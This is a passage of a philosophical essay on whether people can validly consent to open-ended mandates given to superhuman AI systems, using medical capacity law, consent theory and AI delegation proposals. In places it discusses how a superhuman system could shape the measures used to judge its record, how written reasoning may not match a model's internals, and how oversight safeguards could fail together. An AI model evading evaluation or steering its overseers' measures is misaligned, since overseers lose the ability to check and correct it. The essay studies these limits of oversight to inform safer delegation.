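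The institute also commissioned a US poll. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion.

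The buy-in condition addresses only the complaint that the public wasn't asked, because people can approve of something without grasping what it would do to them. The scientific consensus condition is more relevant to understanding, since it would rule out some of the worst outcomes. But scientists could agree that a system is safe and controllable while nobody knew how it would change their own life. One signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, did object that superintelligence would be a power that "we could neither understand nor control".

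If Fry is right, a referendum wouldn't solve the problem, because it would collect millions of consents with the same defect as the owner's. Häggström's voters could be well informed about the risks and still be unable to foresee what the system would do to their lives. Their approval might be worth having anyway, because an election can settle a question without each voter appreciating the consequences of the result. But then the authority of their approval doesn't come from individual consent, and anyone who thinks the owner's mandate is invalid has to explain why she must appreciate the consequences when voters don't have to.

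### Effects on other people

Even a principal with perfect foresight could authorize only what happens to herself. In 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and gave more than a thousand people serious radiation exposure. Even if the designers had predicted the yield exactly, their agreement to it would have given them no right to expose anyone else.

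Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when resigning from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This complaint would be fair even if the companies knew the odds exactly.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of causing human extinction. Aaronson calls this limit his Faust parameter and treats it as a matter of individual judgment, which is awkward when one person's limit decides what happens to everybody. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

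Whether a principal has authorized effects on himself is therefore a separate problem from whether he imposes effects on others. If the new model affected only the laboratory head, he would impose nothing on anyone else, but he might still have failed to authorize what happens to him.

Some actions that affect other people don't need their consent. The owner may close a workshop or undercut a rival without asking anyone, and Häggström's point about vetoes helps explain why. But she must not expose people to serious danger for profit, and she cannot give the system a permission she doesn't have herself.

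Much of the public argument about superhuman AI concerns risks to others, so it supports the view less than it might seem to. Those risks could justify forbidding the laboratory head's mandate even if he appreciated it fully. The owner is mainly risking her own savings and working life, so the case that her mandate is invalid has to rest on her failure to appreciate it.

### The missing surrogate

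A relative can usually decide for a patient who lacks capacity, but if everyone fails the appreciation criterion, no human qualifies as a surrogate. The owner's husband, her lawyer and the engineers who built the system cannot foresee its effects on her life any better than she can. An advance directive, in which patients leave instructions in case they lose capacity, would not help either, because she was never able to appreciate such a mandate.

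This is a serious objection, because capacity rules exist largely to protect people. Taking a decision away from a patient protects her if someone else can make it better. If nobody can, invalidating the owner's delegation takes away some of her freedom without obviously making her safer.

The system itself is the only remaining candidate, and there is some case for letting it decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jaworska's argument that many patients with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still have values, even though they can no longer make their own treatment decisions. Jaworska thinks others should, within reason, help these patients pursue the ends they can no longer pursue alone. An aligned superhuman system would presumably be very good at giving this kind of help. The owner knows what she wants for her firm, and the system could work out whether a five-year mandate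 would achieve it.

A superhuman system acting as surrogate would be ruling on its own powers, which we would hardly accept from a human guardian. Someone would also have to appoint it, and because that appointment would itself be a mandate, it would be invalid for the same reason as the mandate it was meant to make valid.

A better reply is that the owner doesn't need a surrogate. Mary Northern needed one because the gangrene in her feet was likely to kill her. In medical research, if a subject cannot consent and nobody else is entitled to consent for her, researchers can leave her out. The owner's mandate is more like the research, because her firm can carry on under her or a human manager and nobody has to choose on her behalf. The reply is less convincing for an owner whose firm will fail within a year unless the system saves it.

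### Whether refusal needs the same capacity

Refusing a mandate also has consequences that nobody can appreciate. If the owner turns the system down, a rival may authorize one and drive her out of business with products no human would have thought of. If the laboratory head turns it down, a less careful laboratory may build the new model first, or a cure for some disease may be delayed by ten years. So if failing to appreciate the consequences invalidates an authorization, it seems to invalidate a refusal too.

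Bioethicists disagree about whether consent and refusal need the same capacity. On the symmetrical view, accepting and refusing are two possible answers to a single decision, so a patient who is competent to make it may answer either way. Culver and Gert's objection to the sliding scale supports this view. On the asymmetrical view, the threshold depends on the risk of each answer. If a patient will die without a safe and effective treatment, she might be competent to accept it but not to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal would do her far more harm than a mistaken acceptance.

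A defender of the view would want the higher threshold to apply to saying yes to superhuman AI. One reason, from Aguirre, is that humanity can wait until the technology is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas rushing could be the end of everyone. But waiting also has drawbacks. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback, and some people would die before the cures arrived. Aaronson's 2% limit rests partly on the hope that AI will save humanity from other threats.

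An assessor also has to know that refusal is safer before setting a lower threshold for it, and this is hard to know if everyone fails the criterion. The owner can make a reasonable guess because she has run the firm before and has seen how it can go wrong. The laboratory head has less evidence because his future after a refusal may depend on what other laboratories' systems do.

A better reply is probably that refusal doesn't need the same authority as consent, because only consent changes what other people may do to someone. If a man is too confused to understand a cosmetic operation, the surgeon may not operate whether he says yes or no, so nobody needs to check whether he appreciates the consequences of refusing. An incompetent refusal stops being binding only if somebody else has the authority to override it. The owner has no surrogate with that authority, so her refusal stands even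 if consent and refusal need the same capacity.

On this reply, the invalidity of the mandate implies only that the owner's agreement doesn't give the supplier permission to take over her firm. It doesn't imply that she ought to refuse the mandate or that she would be better off if she did. Oddly, she would probably keep the profits if the system tripled them, but if it ruined her she could say that she never validly agreed and demand her savings back. Few suppliers would deal with her or anyone else on those terms. In practice, the view would amount to a ban on such mandates to protect principals, none of whom could tell whether the ban made them better off.

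## The view that universal failure discredits the criterion

If every pupil in a school fails an exam, even the brilliant ones, the teachers will probably blame the exam. The owner of the firm and the head of the laboratory are about as capable as people get. If neither they nor anyone who might advise them can appreciate a mandate to superhuman AI, perhaps the criterion is at fault. Someone who thinks so will reject step 1 of the argument, that a mandate is valid only if the principal appreciates it.

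People who hold this view can still support using the criterion in hospitals, where it identifies patients who no longer recognize their own situation. They deny only that it applies to a decision no human could appreciate.

### The inclusivity constraint

The most direct support for this view is the inclusivity constraint, the principle that any theory of capacity must count most ordinary adults as having capacity most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Buchanan and Brock, along with a 1998 work by Appelbaum, for this principle. An account that violates the constraint fails, however well it fits the clinical cases.

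The constraint comes from practice rather than from a theory of the mind. People are mostly free to make their own choices, including ones that harm them, and informed consent arose from a movement to give patients more power. It would be intolerable for medicine to apply a much stricter rule than the rest of society does. Bioethicists already avoid demanding standards for this reason. They tend to leave it vague how well a patient must reason, probably because a precise standard might exclude most people, and a standard that excludes everyone looks even worse.

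English judges have said something similar. *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned what a man who wanted sexual relations with women had to understand in order to make that decision. The court said there should be a practical limit on the consequences that people must foresee. Requiring someone whose capacity is in doubt to foresee more than people of full capacity do would reduce their autonomy. By that standard, the owner can hardly fail for foreseeing as little as everybody else. But the court was comparing the man with people who make such decisions every day, and nobody routinely hands firms to superhuman systems.

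The constraint is also weaker than it first appears, because it covers only most decisions by most adults. Suppose a thousand people each make a hundred important decisions, one of which is to give a mandate to a superhuman system. If they all lack capacity for that decision but have it for the rest, they have capacity in 99% of cases, which surely satisfies the constraint.

So the verdict on superhuman AI doesn't violate the constraint, though the reason for the verdict might. If the owner fails because she can't describe her life in the fourth year, then by the same standard people probably lack the capacity to marry, emigrate or start a company, and the constraint rules that standard out. A defender of the argument can avoid this problem by requiring only the rough foresight that most adults have when they make ordinary decisions, which the owner might still lack.

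This could change if superhuman systems came to run most firms, households and pension funds. Mandates might then make up a large share of people's important decisions, and an account that was once inclusive enough would become too restrictive. A constraint that derives from the needs of practice may have to change with the practice, even if it is odd for a theory of capacity to become unacceptable because a product is widely used.

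The reason behind the constraint supports the owner's case more than the laboratory head's. The owner is already allowed to sell her firm or stake it on one product without a capacity test, so it seems inconsistent to require one now. The laboratory head's choice could harm everyone else, and a freedom to make self-harming choices doesn't extend very far to choices like that.

### The parallel with medical research

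Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, makes a parallel argument about understanding, which is another of the usual conditions for valid consent.

1. On the standard view, consent to medical research is valid only if the participants adequately understand what the researchers tell them.
2. Many otherwise competent participants do not.
3. So many trials that seem unobjectionable are unethical, because the researchers never obtained the consent they needed.

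Bromwich calls this a surprising conclusion and says that anyone who thinks many of these trials are still ethical must revisit the standard view. Gopal Sreenivasan, to whom Bromwich is replying, argues that the requirement needs an impressive justification if enforcing it would endanger valuable research.

The evidence for the second step is fairly strong. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested what trial participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of correct answers in any study or subgroup, excluding one study whose participants could look up the answers in the consent form.

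| What participants had to know | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the study | 81% | 100% |
| That they were free to withdraw | 63% | 98% |
| The benefits | 51% | 76% |
| That taking part was voluntary | 21% | 96% |
| That they would not know which treatment they got | 14% | 75% |
| What a placebo is for | 13% | 87% |
| That chance decided who got which treatment | 10% | 96% |
| The risks and side effects | 7% | 100% |

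Participants may not notice what they have missed. In an Argentine study, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high. The ranges are wide partly because the researchers asked different questions at different times. One team tested people before they had consented, and another tested some participants five years later, when they may have forgotten.

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already been proven best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. In addition, 64% did not recognize that a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

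Millum and Bromwich also describe a panel of experts, convened by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, that agreed on the facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing them and taking a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were now unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. Looking at a real case may have shown these experts that they had never really thought people needed to understand all of the facts, though a critic would say they lowered the standard because people couldn't meet it.

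Someone could argue in the same way that if it seems wrong to call every mandate for superhuman AI invalid, the appreciation requirement must be dropped.

One can also run the argument in reverse. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska keep the requirement of understanding and conclude from the comprehension studies that current practice is ethically questionable. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is more confident that the trials are ethical or that consent requires understanding. Most researchers and ethicists seem fairly confident about the trials. Millum and Bromwich note that the reaction to the studies has been muted and that research continues much as before. Nobody has that kind of confidence in a five-year mandate to a superhuman system, because nobody has granted one and seen how it went. So the parallel argument about AI lacks the main premise of Bromwich's version, that the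 practice in question is ethical.

The comprehension studies also don't show that anybody is unable to understand. For each item in the table, at least half of some group got it right. Many of those who got it wrong could presumably have got it right with a clearer form or more time, but it isn't obvious that any form would help the owner.

### What a person has to understand

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) argues that consent requires less than the standard view demands, and that a person must understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

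A person knows what they are consenting to only if they and the other party share an understanding of what that party may now do. Suppose a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and he agrees because he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it. He hasn't given her permission to use a needle. If he understands that she will put a needle in his arm and take some blood, he has consented, even if he knows nothing about the risks or why she wants the blood. People likewise sell laptops and lend cars without asking what the other person will do with them.

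This account allows for a good deal of ignorance. In one of the paper's examples, Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time. He doesn't know what it will be like, but his consent is valid because he knows how his partner proposes to touch him. In another, Miguel, who has lung cancer, agrees to an experimental injection after his doctor tells him about two risks and adds that there may be unknown ones. There are two more, which no scientist has thought of. His consent is still valid, and Millum and Bromwich point out that if unknown risks invalidated consent, nobody could give valid consent.

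They intend the account to cover contracts as well as medicine, so it should apply to the owner. She seems to meet its requirements, because she knows that she is signing away control, that she could refuse, and that the system may do as it sees fit with her firm for five years.

It may matter what the owner thinks "run the firm" means. Vincent, another of the paper's patients, agrees to let a doctor insert a needle for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a much larger one. Vincent has consented to the large needle if he and the doctor both meant any medical needle, even though he had no idea such large ones existed, but not if he meant only the thin kind. Similarly, if the owner meant the sorts of things managers do, the system has no permission to turn her firm into something unrecognizable. Its most original decisions would then be the most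 likely to fall outside what she agreed to. The supplier could address this by stating in the contract that the system may do things she would never think of.

A harder problem is that the system may identify risks it cannot explain. Millum and Bromwich say that if Miguel's doctor had known of a third risk and kept quiet, his consent would have been invalid, even though he would have understood the same facts. By withholding the risk, she would have controlled his decision. A system isn't hiding a risk if it tries to disclose it but cannot make a human understand. But it has to choose which simplified version the owner hears, and that choice could decide her answer.

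None of this removes the appreciation criterion, because Millum and Bromwich presuppose that the person consenting is capable of autonomous decision-making, and they leave the analysis of that capacity to others. The elderly woman with gangrene shows why their account can't replace the criterion. She might well understand that her surgeons want permission to amputate, how to refuse, and what they would do if she agreed, and still not believe that anything was wrong with her feet.

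*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) also distinguishes what a person has understood from what she is able to understand. In its example, an asthmatic named Dawn reads the consent form for two minutes, gets bored and goes back to the television. Her consent may still be valid, because the researchers gave her a fair opportunity to understand. The owner might read everything available and still not learn what the system will do, so her problem, if she has one, isn't a lack of effort.

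The same paper says that a plausible account of consent must make valid consent possible. This requirement resembles the inclusivity constraint and has the same limit, because even if nobody can validly consent to one kind of act, people can still consent to everything else.

Bromwich and Millum also hold that anyone who makes something a condition of valid consent should be able to explain why consent fails without it. This constraint is more awkward for the argument. Their explanation for incapacity is that people can exercise their rights only if they have certain abilities, including the ability to decide on the basis of reasons. The owner seems to have that ability. Her reasons may be that her competitors use such systems, that she is tired, and that the alternative is to sell. A defender of the argument has to name the ability she lacks and explain why her permission should depend on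 it, not just say that she would decide better if she could see the future.

Someone who rejects step 1 can still deny that the supplier may sign up anyone who asks. Millum and Bromwich (2021) describe Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains it, and asks no questions. He may understand enough for valid consent, but it would still seem wrong to enroll him. Millum and Bromwich think researchers probably have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. If suppliers of superhuman systems had such a duty, it could justify delays, independent advice and sometimes a refusal to sell, without implying that the owner's consent is invalid.

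### The English rule about impairment

English law gives the owner a simpler defense. Under section 2(1) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people lack capacity only if they cannot decide "because of" an impairment of their mind or brain or a disturbance in how it works. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this the diagnostic test.

39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013) summarizes a case in which the Court of Appeal stressed that an inability to decide must exist "because of" a person's impairment. PC, a woman with a learning disability, had married NC while he was in prison for serious sexual offenses. She believed he was innocent and wanted to live with him after his release. A judge found that she could not understand or weigh the danger he posed, and that this "significantly relates" to her disability. The Court of Appeal allowed the couple's appeal.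 It doubted that "significantly relates" was enough to meet the "because of" requirement. The judge had also not explained why PC could decide to marry NC, and could decide nearly everything else, but could not decide to live with him. The court observed that many women may be in relationships with men whom professionals regard as predatory, but it has no power to protect them from a judgment they have the capacity to make.

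In *JB*, the Supreme Court said that a court should first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and then whether there is a clear causal link between that inability and an impairment or disturbance. Mondaq's *lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations should be based on a clear causative nexus* reports a later case in which the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal because the lower court had applied the wrong test.

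The owner would pass even if a court answered the first question against her. A machine's greater ability doesn't make a healthy brain impaired, just as faster cars don't make anyone lame, so a limit that all humans share is not incapacity in English law.

But this rule determines which people the state may protect from their own decisions. Without it, a court could take over the affairs of anyone whose judgment it distrusted. This would be disastrous for people like PC and eventually for everyone else. That is an excellent reason to require an impairment before a court intervenes, but it doesn't show that a person without an impairment has authorized whatever she signs. Suppose a tourist signs a contract in a language he can't read, and the seller knows he can't read it. No court would find that the tourist lacks capacity, since his brain isn't impaired, but morally he has hardly agreed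 to the terms.

The order of the questions in *JB* leaves room for the argument against the mandate. A person can be unable to make a decision and still not lack capacity, if something other than an impairment causes the inability. Someone who thinks the owner's mandate is invalid can therefore concede that she has legal capacity and still argue that she is unable to make the decision. Parliament could also repeal the impairment requirement, and it would be strange if that changed whether the supplier wrongs her.

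### A test with nobody to sort

On a middle view, the criterion is sound and the problem is the decision people are being asked to make. Capacity tests are meant to separate patients whose choices doctors must honor from those for whom somebody else decides. If everyone fails, the test separates no one, and there is nobody else to decide.

Suppose a fairground ride admits only people taller than 140 centimeters because its harness won't hold anyone shorter. The fair's owner then buys a ride whose harness holds nobody under three meters. The new ride is badly designed, so it would be silly to throw away the height chart because it now excludes everyone, or to tell visitors that they are too short.

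On the middle view, the five-year mandate is like that ride. Nothing is wrong with the firm's owner, and she keeps her authority over the rest of her life. The supplier should shorten the term, list the system's powers, give her a veto over closures, or otherwise change the offer until at least some people can appreciate it. The criterion is useful again once some people pass and others fail.

English law already requires something like this on a smaller scale. Under section 3(2) of the Mental Capacity Act, a person counts as able to understand if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances. In *JB*, the Supreme Court added that someone who can't understand how many hypothetical partners might respond to him may be able to understand how one particular partner would. So a person who can't make a general decision may be able to make a narrower one. Millum and Bromwich (2021)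 likewise partly blame poor comprehension on consent forms, which are long, hard to read and easily mistaken for the terms and conditions that people accept without reading.

However, a better form doesn't change the treatment, whereas a smaller mandate is a different and less valuable product. People would hire a superhuman system partly because it will do things nobody would have thought of. If the laboratory head approves only the experiments his staff can follow, the research may go little faster than it would without the system.

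Some people object to sorting people by mental capacity at all. *5 Myths about Mental Capacity* (Ruck Keene, 2025) quotes the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which denies that mental capacity is an objective, natural phenomenon. The committee complains that capacity tests are presented as measuring the inner workings of the mind and are then used to deny equal recognition before the law to those who fail. Ruck Keene lists the idea that capacity is an invalid concept among the myths. Even if the committee is right, its complaint is that capacity tests single people out, which a test that everyone fails would not do.

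A more serious weakness of the middle view is that a test can reveal something true even when everyone gets the same result. If every patient on a ward has a fever, a nurse can't decide whom to treat first by checking who has one, but the patients are all still feverish. Similarly, perhaps nobody can appreciate the mandate, and perhaps that affects whether anyone can authorize it, even though it gives no reason to prefer one decision-maker to another.

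The middle view still has to cover the case where the supplier refuses to change the offer and the owner signs anyway. If her signature is valid, appreciation wasn't necessary and step 1 is false. If it is invalid, the argument's conclusion holds for this mandate, and the middle view adds that the supplier should fix the problem. The second answer seems to fit better, since the operator of the ride may not let people on just because all of them are too short.

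It would also be strange if the conclusion depended on whether literally everyone failed. Suppose one extraordinary person could appreciate the mandate. The test would then distinguish between people again, and the owner would be judged to lack capacity rather than to have received a badly designed offer, even though neither she nor the offer had changed. Defenders of the middle view could perhaps accept this, since the person who passed could advise her. But they would do better to say that an offer is badly designed when nearly everyone fails, and leave the exact number open.

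## The view that a principal can appreciate an open-ended mandate

A woman who gives her brother power of attorney may be letting him decide whether to sell her house. To appreciate what she is signing, she needs to know that he could sell it, that she might dislike the result, and how to cancel the document, but she doesn't need to know what he will decide.

Some people would say that the firm's owner is in much the same position. They reject step 2 of the argument, that she must grasp the mandate's downstream effects on her own situation, and say she only has to appreciate the act of authorizing the system. This means accepting, as on the acknowledgement reading, that the outcome is unknown and that she could be ruined with no way to stop it. It also means recognizing that if she refuses, she will have to keep running the firm herself or hire a manager.

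The main argument for this view is that people only have to appreciate the decisions they make themselves, and the owner makes one decision, which is to hand over control. The system decides whether to close the old workshop in the fourth year. On this argument, she does not have to foresee the closure, just as she would not have to if she had hired a human manager.

Step 2 would also forbid delegation where it is most useful. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that Congress often creates an expert agency because it can't understand what is happening in some field. If Congress had to understand the field first, it would have little need for the agency.

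Appreciating one's own ignorance takes some insight. Suppose another owner expects the system to do what she would have done, only faster. She may know a lot about AI, but unlike the first owner, who merely has no picture of her future, she has a false one. An assessor could tell them apart by adapting Appelbaum's questions for patients and asking what might go wrong. If the second owner answers that such a clever system would never let her firm fail, she is wrongly assuming that a system trying to help her is bound to succeed.

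This view may seem to make appreciation too easy. A man who signed a contract to obey a stranger for life could count as appreciating it because he knew that he had no idea what the stranger would order. But someone who holds the view can still agree that the contract is void, because there may be good reasons not to enforce a contract that the signer fully appreciated.

A more serious difficulty is that the principal has to appreciate what they could lose, which is hard if nothing limits the loss. The owner can at least put a figure on her savings, but the head of the laboratory can't do the same for what he could lose, because the new model might affect almost everything he cares about.

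### Limiting a loss that nobody can predict

Suppose the firm's assets are worth $2 million. Instead of the five-year mandate, the owner could grant one that expires after 30 days and puts at most 5% of the assets at risk. The last row of the table applies the rough rule from the discussion of the sliding scale to an assessor who tolerates an expected loss of $2,000.

| | Capped mandate | Five-year mandate |
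|---|---|---|
| Time before she can stop | 30 days | About 1,826 days |
| Most she can lose | $100,000 | $2 million, plus any debts she has guaranteed |
| Left in the worst case | $1.9 million | Nothing, and perhaps debts |
| Acceptable chance that she has misjudged her interests | 2% | 0.1% or less |

The owner can work out the $100,000 limit without knowing anything about the system's plans. If the cap is effective, she can't lose more than $100,000 whatever the system does, so her expected loss can't exceed that amount whichever probabilities are correct. She can therefore know the most she could lose under the capped mandate, even though nobody can give her reliable odds for either mandate.

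This protection weakens if she keeps renewing the mandate. If the system lost 5% of the remaining assets under each one, she would have about $1.08 million after twelve mandates and only $92,000 after sixty, or about five years. Sixty capped mandates could ruin her almost as thoroughly as a single uncapped one. But she would have had 59 chances to stop, and if she had stopped after three bad months, she would still have $1.71 million.

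The cap also covers only money. In 30 days, the system could dismiss a foreman who has worked there for twenty years, or send customers an email that the owner would never have approved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter safeguards for tasks that can't be undone, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organization. Drafting an email is reversible, so she could let the system write drafts freely and have someone read them before they go out.

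### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A principal may also be able to appreciate a mandate if they can check the result before relying on it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. He says that he guided the approach but Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he released the proof before mastering the mathematics around it.

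Still, he knew exactly what he was looking for. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several programs had checked the proof.

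Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four machine checks of the proof had finished without errors by November 21. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein has also written a guide for human readers. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove outright.

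So a person can appreciate a mandate even if they cannot follow the system's steps. If Claude had failed, Alpöge would have had a file that the checkers rejected, and he could have foreseen that outcome as well as anyone.

The proof did affect him in a way no computer could check. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he has described the proof as the loss of a guiding light. It would be odd to call his mandate invalid because he hadn't foreseen this before he gave Claude the task, though a strict reading of step 2 might require that foresight.

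Even when a computer confirms that a mathematical proof establishes a formal statement, a person still has to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The post also discusses 290 of OpenAI's recent mathematical results that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

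The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike this year in bugs found in Lean's checkers, after AI became very good at finding them. Breitner had just created one of the checkers that the community used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

### Which mandates have a check

Alpöge's mandate was easy to appreciate because he could state the goal precisely in advance and have the result checked before anything depended on it. Some business tasks are similar. If the owner asks for a delivery schedule that reaches every customer with two vans, a clerk can check the schedule before the vans leave. Tomašev and colleagues call this property verifiability. They think people can delegate highly verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs, without trusting the agent, whereas open-ended research requires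 either a trusted agent or expensive oversight.

The owner of a firm can't write down in advance everything that would count as running it well for five years. If closing the workshop is a mistake, the owner will see that in the accounts only after the workshop is gone.

The laboratory head's mandate is a mixed case. He can test whether the new model writes better code than the old one before he releases it, but it is much harder to test whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. The laboratory head could therefore end up with a model that has passed every test of ability but few useful tests of safety.

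### Judging the system by its record

Even if the owner can't check a decision in advance, she can see how the system's past decisions turned out. This may be enough under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers this conception the most promising basis for letting AI govern. On Rost's account of it, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them, and people must be able to assess its record even if they don't understand its reasoning.

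The owner already has reasons to pay her suppliers on time, keep her best staff and avoid running out of cash. Suppose that over two years of capped mandates, the system has acted on these reasons better than she ever did. She then has good grounds to renew the mandate, even if she doesn't understand any of the system's decisions. Most people treat their accountants roughly this way. Raz's theory is about when an authority is legitimate, not about capacity, but a good record would give the owner some evidence of how the mandate is likely to affect her.

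However, a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that each month there is an independent 1% chance of a decision that would ruin the firm if there were no cap. The owner would have a 79% chance of seeing no such decision in 24 months. Over the 60 months of an uncapped mandate, the chance of at least one such decision would be 45%.

Rost objects that people may be unable to judge the record at all. Rost was writing about a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, and assumed that it at least tries to fulfill its mandate. To assess its record, people have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But the system may change the world so much that no comparison is possible, and it can anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. For example, the owner might compare her profits with those of a similar firm in the next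 town. If the system has taken half of that firm's customers, the comparison no longer shows how she would have done without the system.

Rost raises another problem for defending AI government by its results alone. To evaluate the results independently, people have to know how well their measures track what they value, and the system may be the only party able to work that out. Suppose staff turnover at the firm falls from 20% a year to 5%. The staff may be happier, or the system may have made their jobs so specialized that nobody else would hire them. If the owner can't tell which, she can ask the system, but then she is relying on it to evaluate itself.

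Something a little like this has already happened in mathematics. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. But a patient expert could read the 5,600 lines, whereas the owner may be unable to do the equivalent however hard she tries.

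The regress doesn't affect every reason the owner has. She doesn't need superhuman ability to tell whether she can pay her mortgage or whether she is ashamed of what the firm now sells. Her system is aligned, so it isn't trying to fool her, though it may have misunderstood what she wants without either of them noticing. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. That would rule out the five-year mandate but not a capped one whose results she can judge herself.

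### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Caputo thinks their methods could help people decide what to delegate to AI, though he calls his analysis preliminary. In the United States, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly reserve some matters for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI, or at least keep close control of them.

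The laboratory head's mandate could work this way. He could tell the system to make the new model better at medical research without making it harder to shut down, and decide for himself whether it is ready for release. Caputo describes a similar division of labor for setting the thresholds at which a company must evaluate an AI system's risks. An AI might do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

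Administrative law also uses procedure to make up for a lack of understanding. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency's decision was correct, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than reasons it made up afterwards.

It is doubtful that this works for a superhuman system. A judge can usually follow an agency's reasons, even if she couldn't have thought of them. Aguirre's chief executive received plenty of explanations and still couldn't rely on them. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining an AI's internal workings and written reasoning will show people more about its motives than they can ever learn about a human official's. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what is happening inside it.

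Rost adds that overseers who cannot evaluate a superhuman system's performance would lose all the usual safeguards at once, because each one depends on evaluating that performance. By contrast, if a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else.

The owner could still benefit from asking for reasons. If the system reports that it plans to close the workshop because she cares mainly about profit, she can tell it that she doesn't. She knows her own priorities better than it does, or at least can recognize the mistake, even though she can't judge whether the closure would be profitable.

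### Granting powers in stages

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a detailed system for delegating to AI agents. Much of it concerns agents that delegate to other agents, but several of the rules would also suit a human principal. A principal would delegate a task only if somebody could verify the outcome precisely, and would otherwise divide it into smaller tasks until that was possible. New agents would face limits on the value of their transactions, and these limits would loosen as the agents built a good reputation. In high-stakes areas, an agent's permissions would last only as long as the task and would end automatically if something looked suspicious.

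The proposal also addresses who is responsible when one agent hands work to a second, which hands it to a third. At certain points in the chain, which Tomašev and colleagues call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The principal then wouldn't have to trace a mistake through a dozen agents she has never heard of.

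Dividing a mandate into verifiable parts doesn't guarantee that the whole is acceptable. The owner might approve a new supplier in March, shorter hours in June and a cheaper product in September, each for a good reason, and find by Christmas that she owns a firm she dislikes. Tomašev and colleagues note that criminals can similarly split a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. Nobody intends harm in the owner's case, but she still has to review the combined result from time to time.

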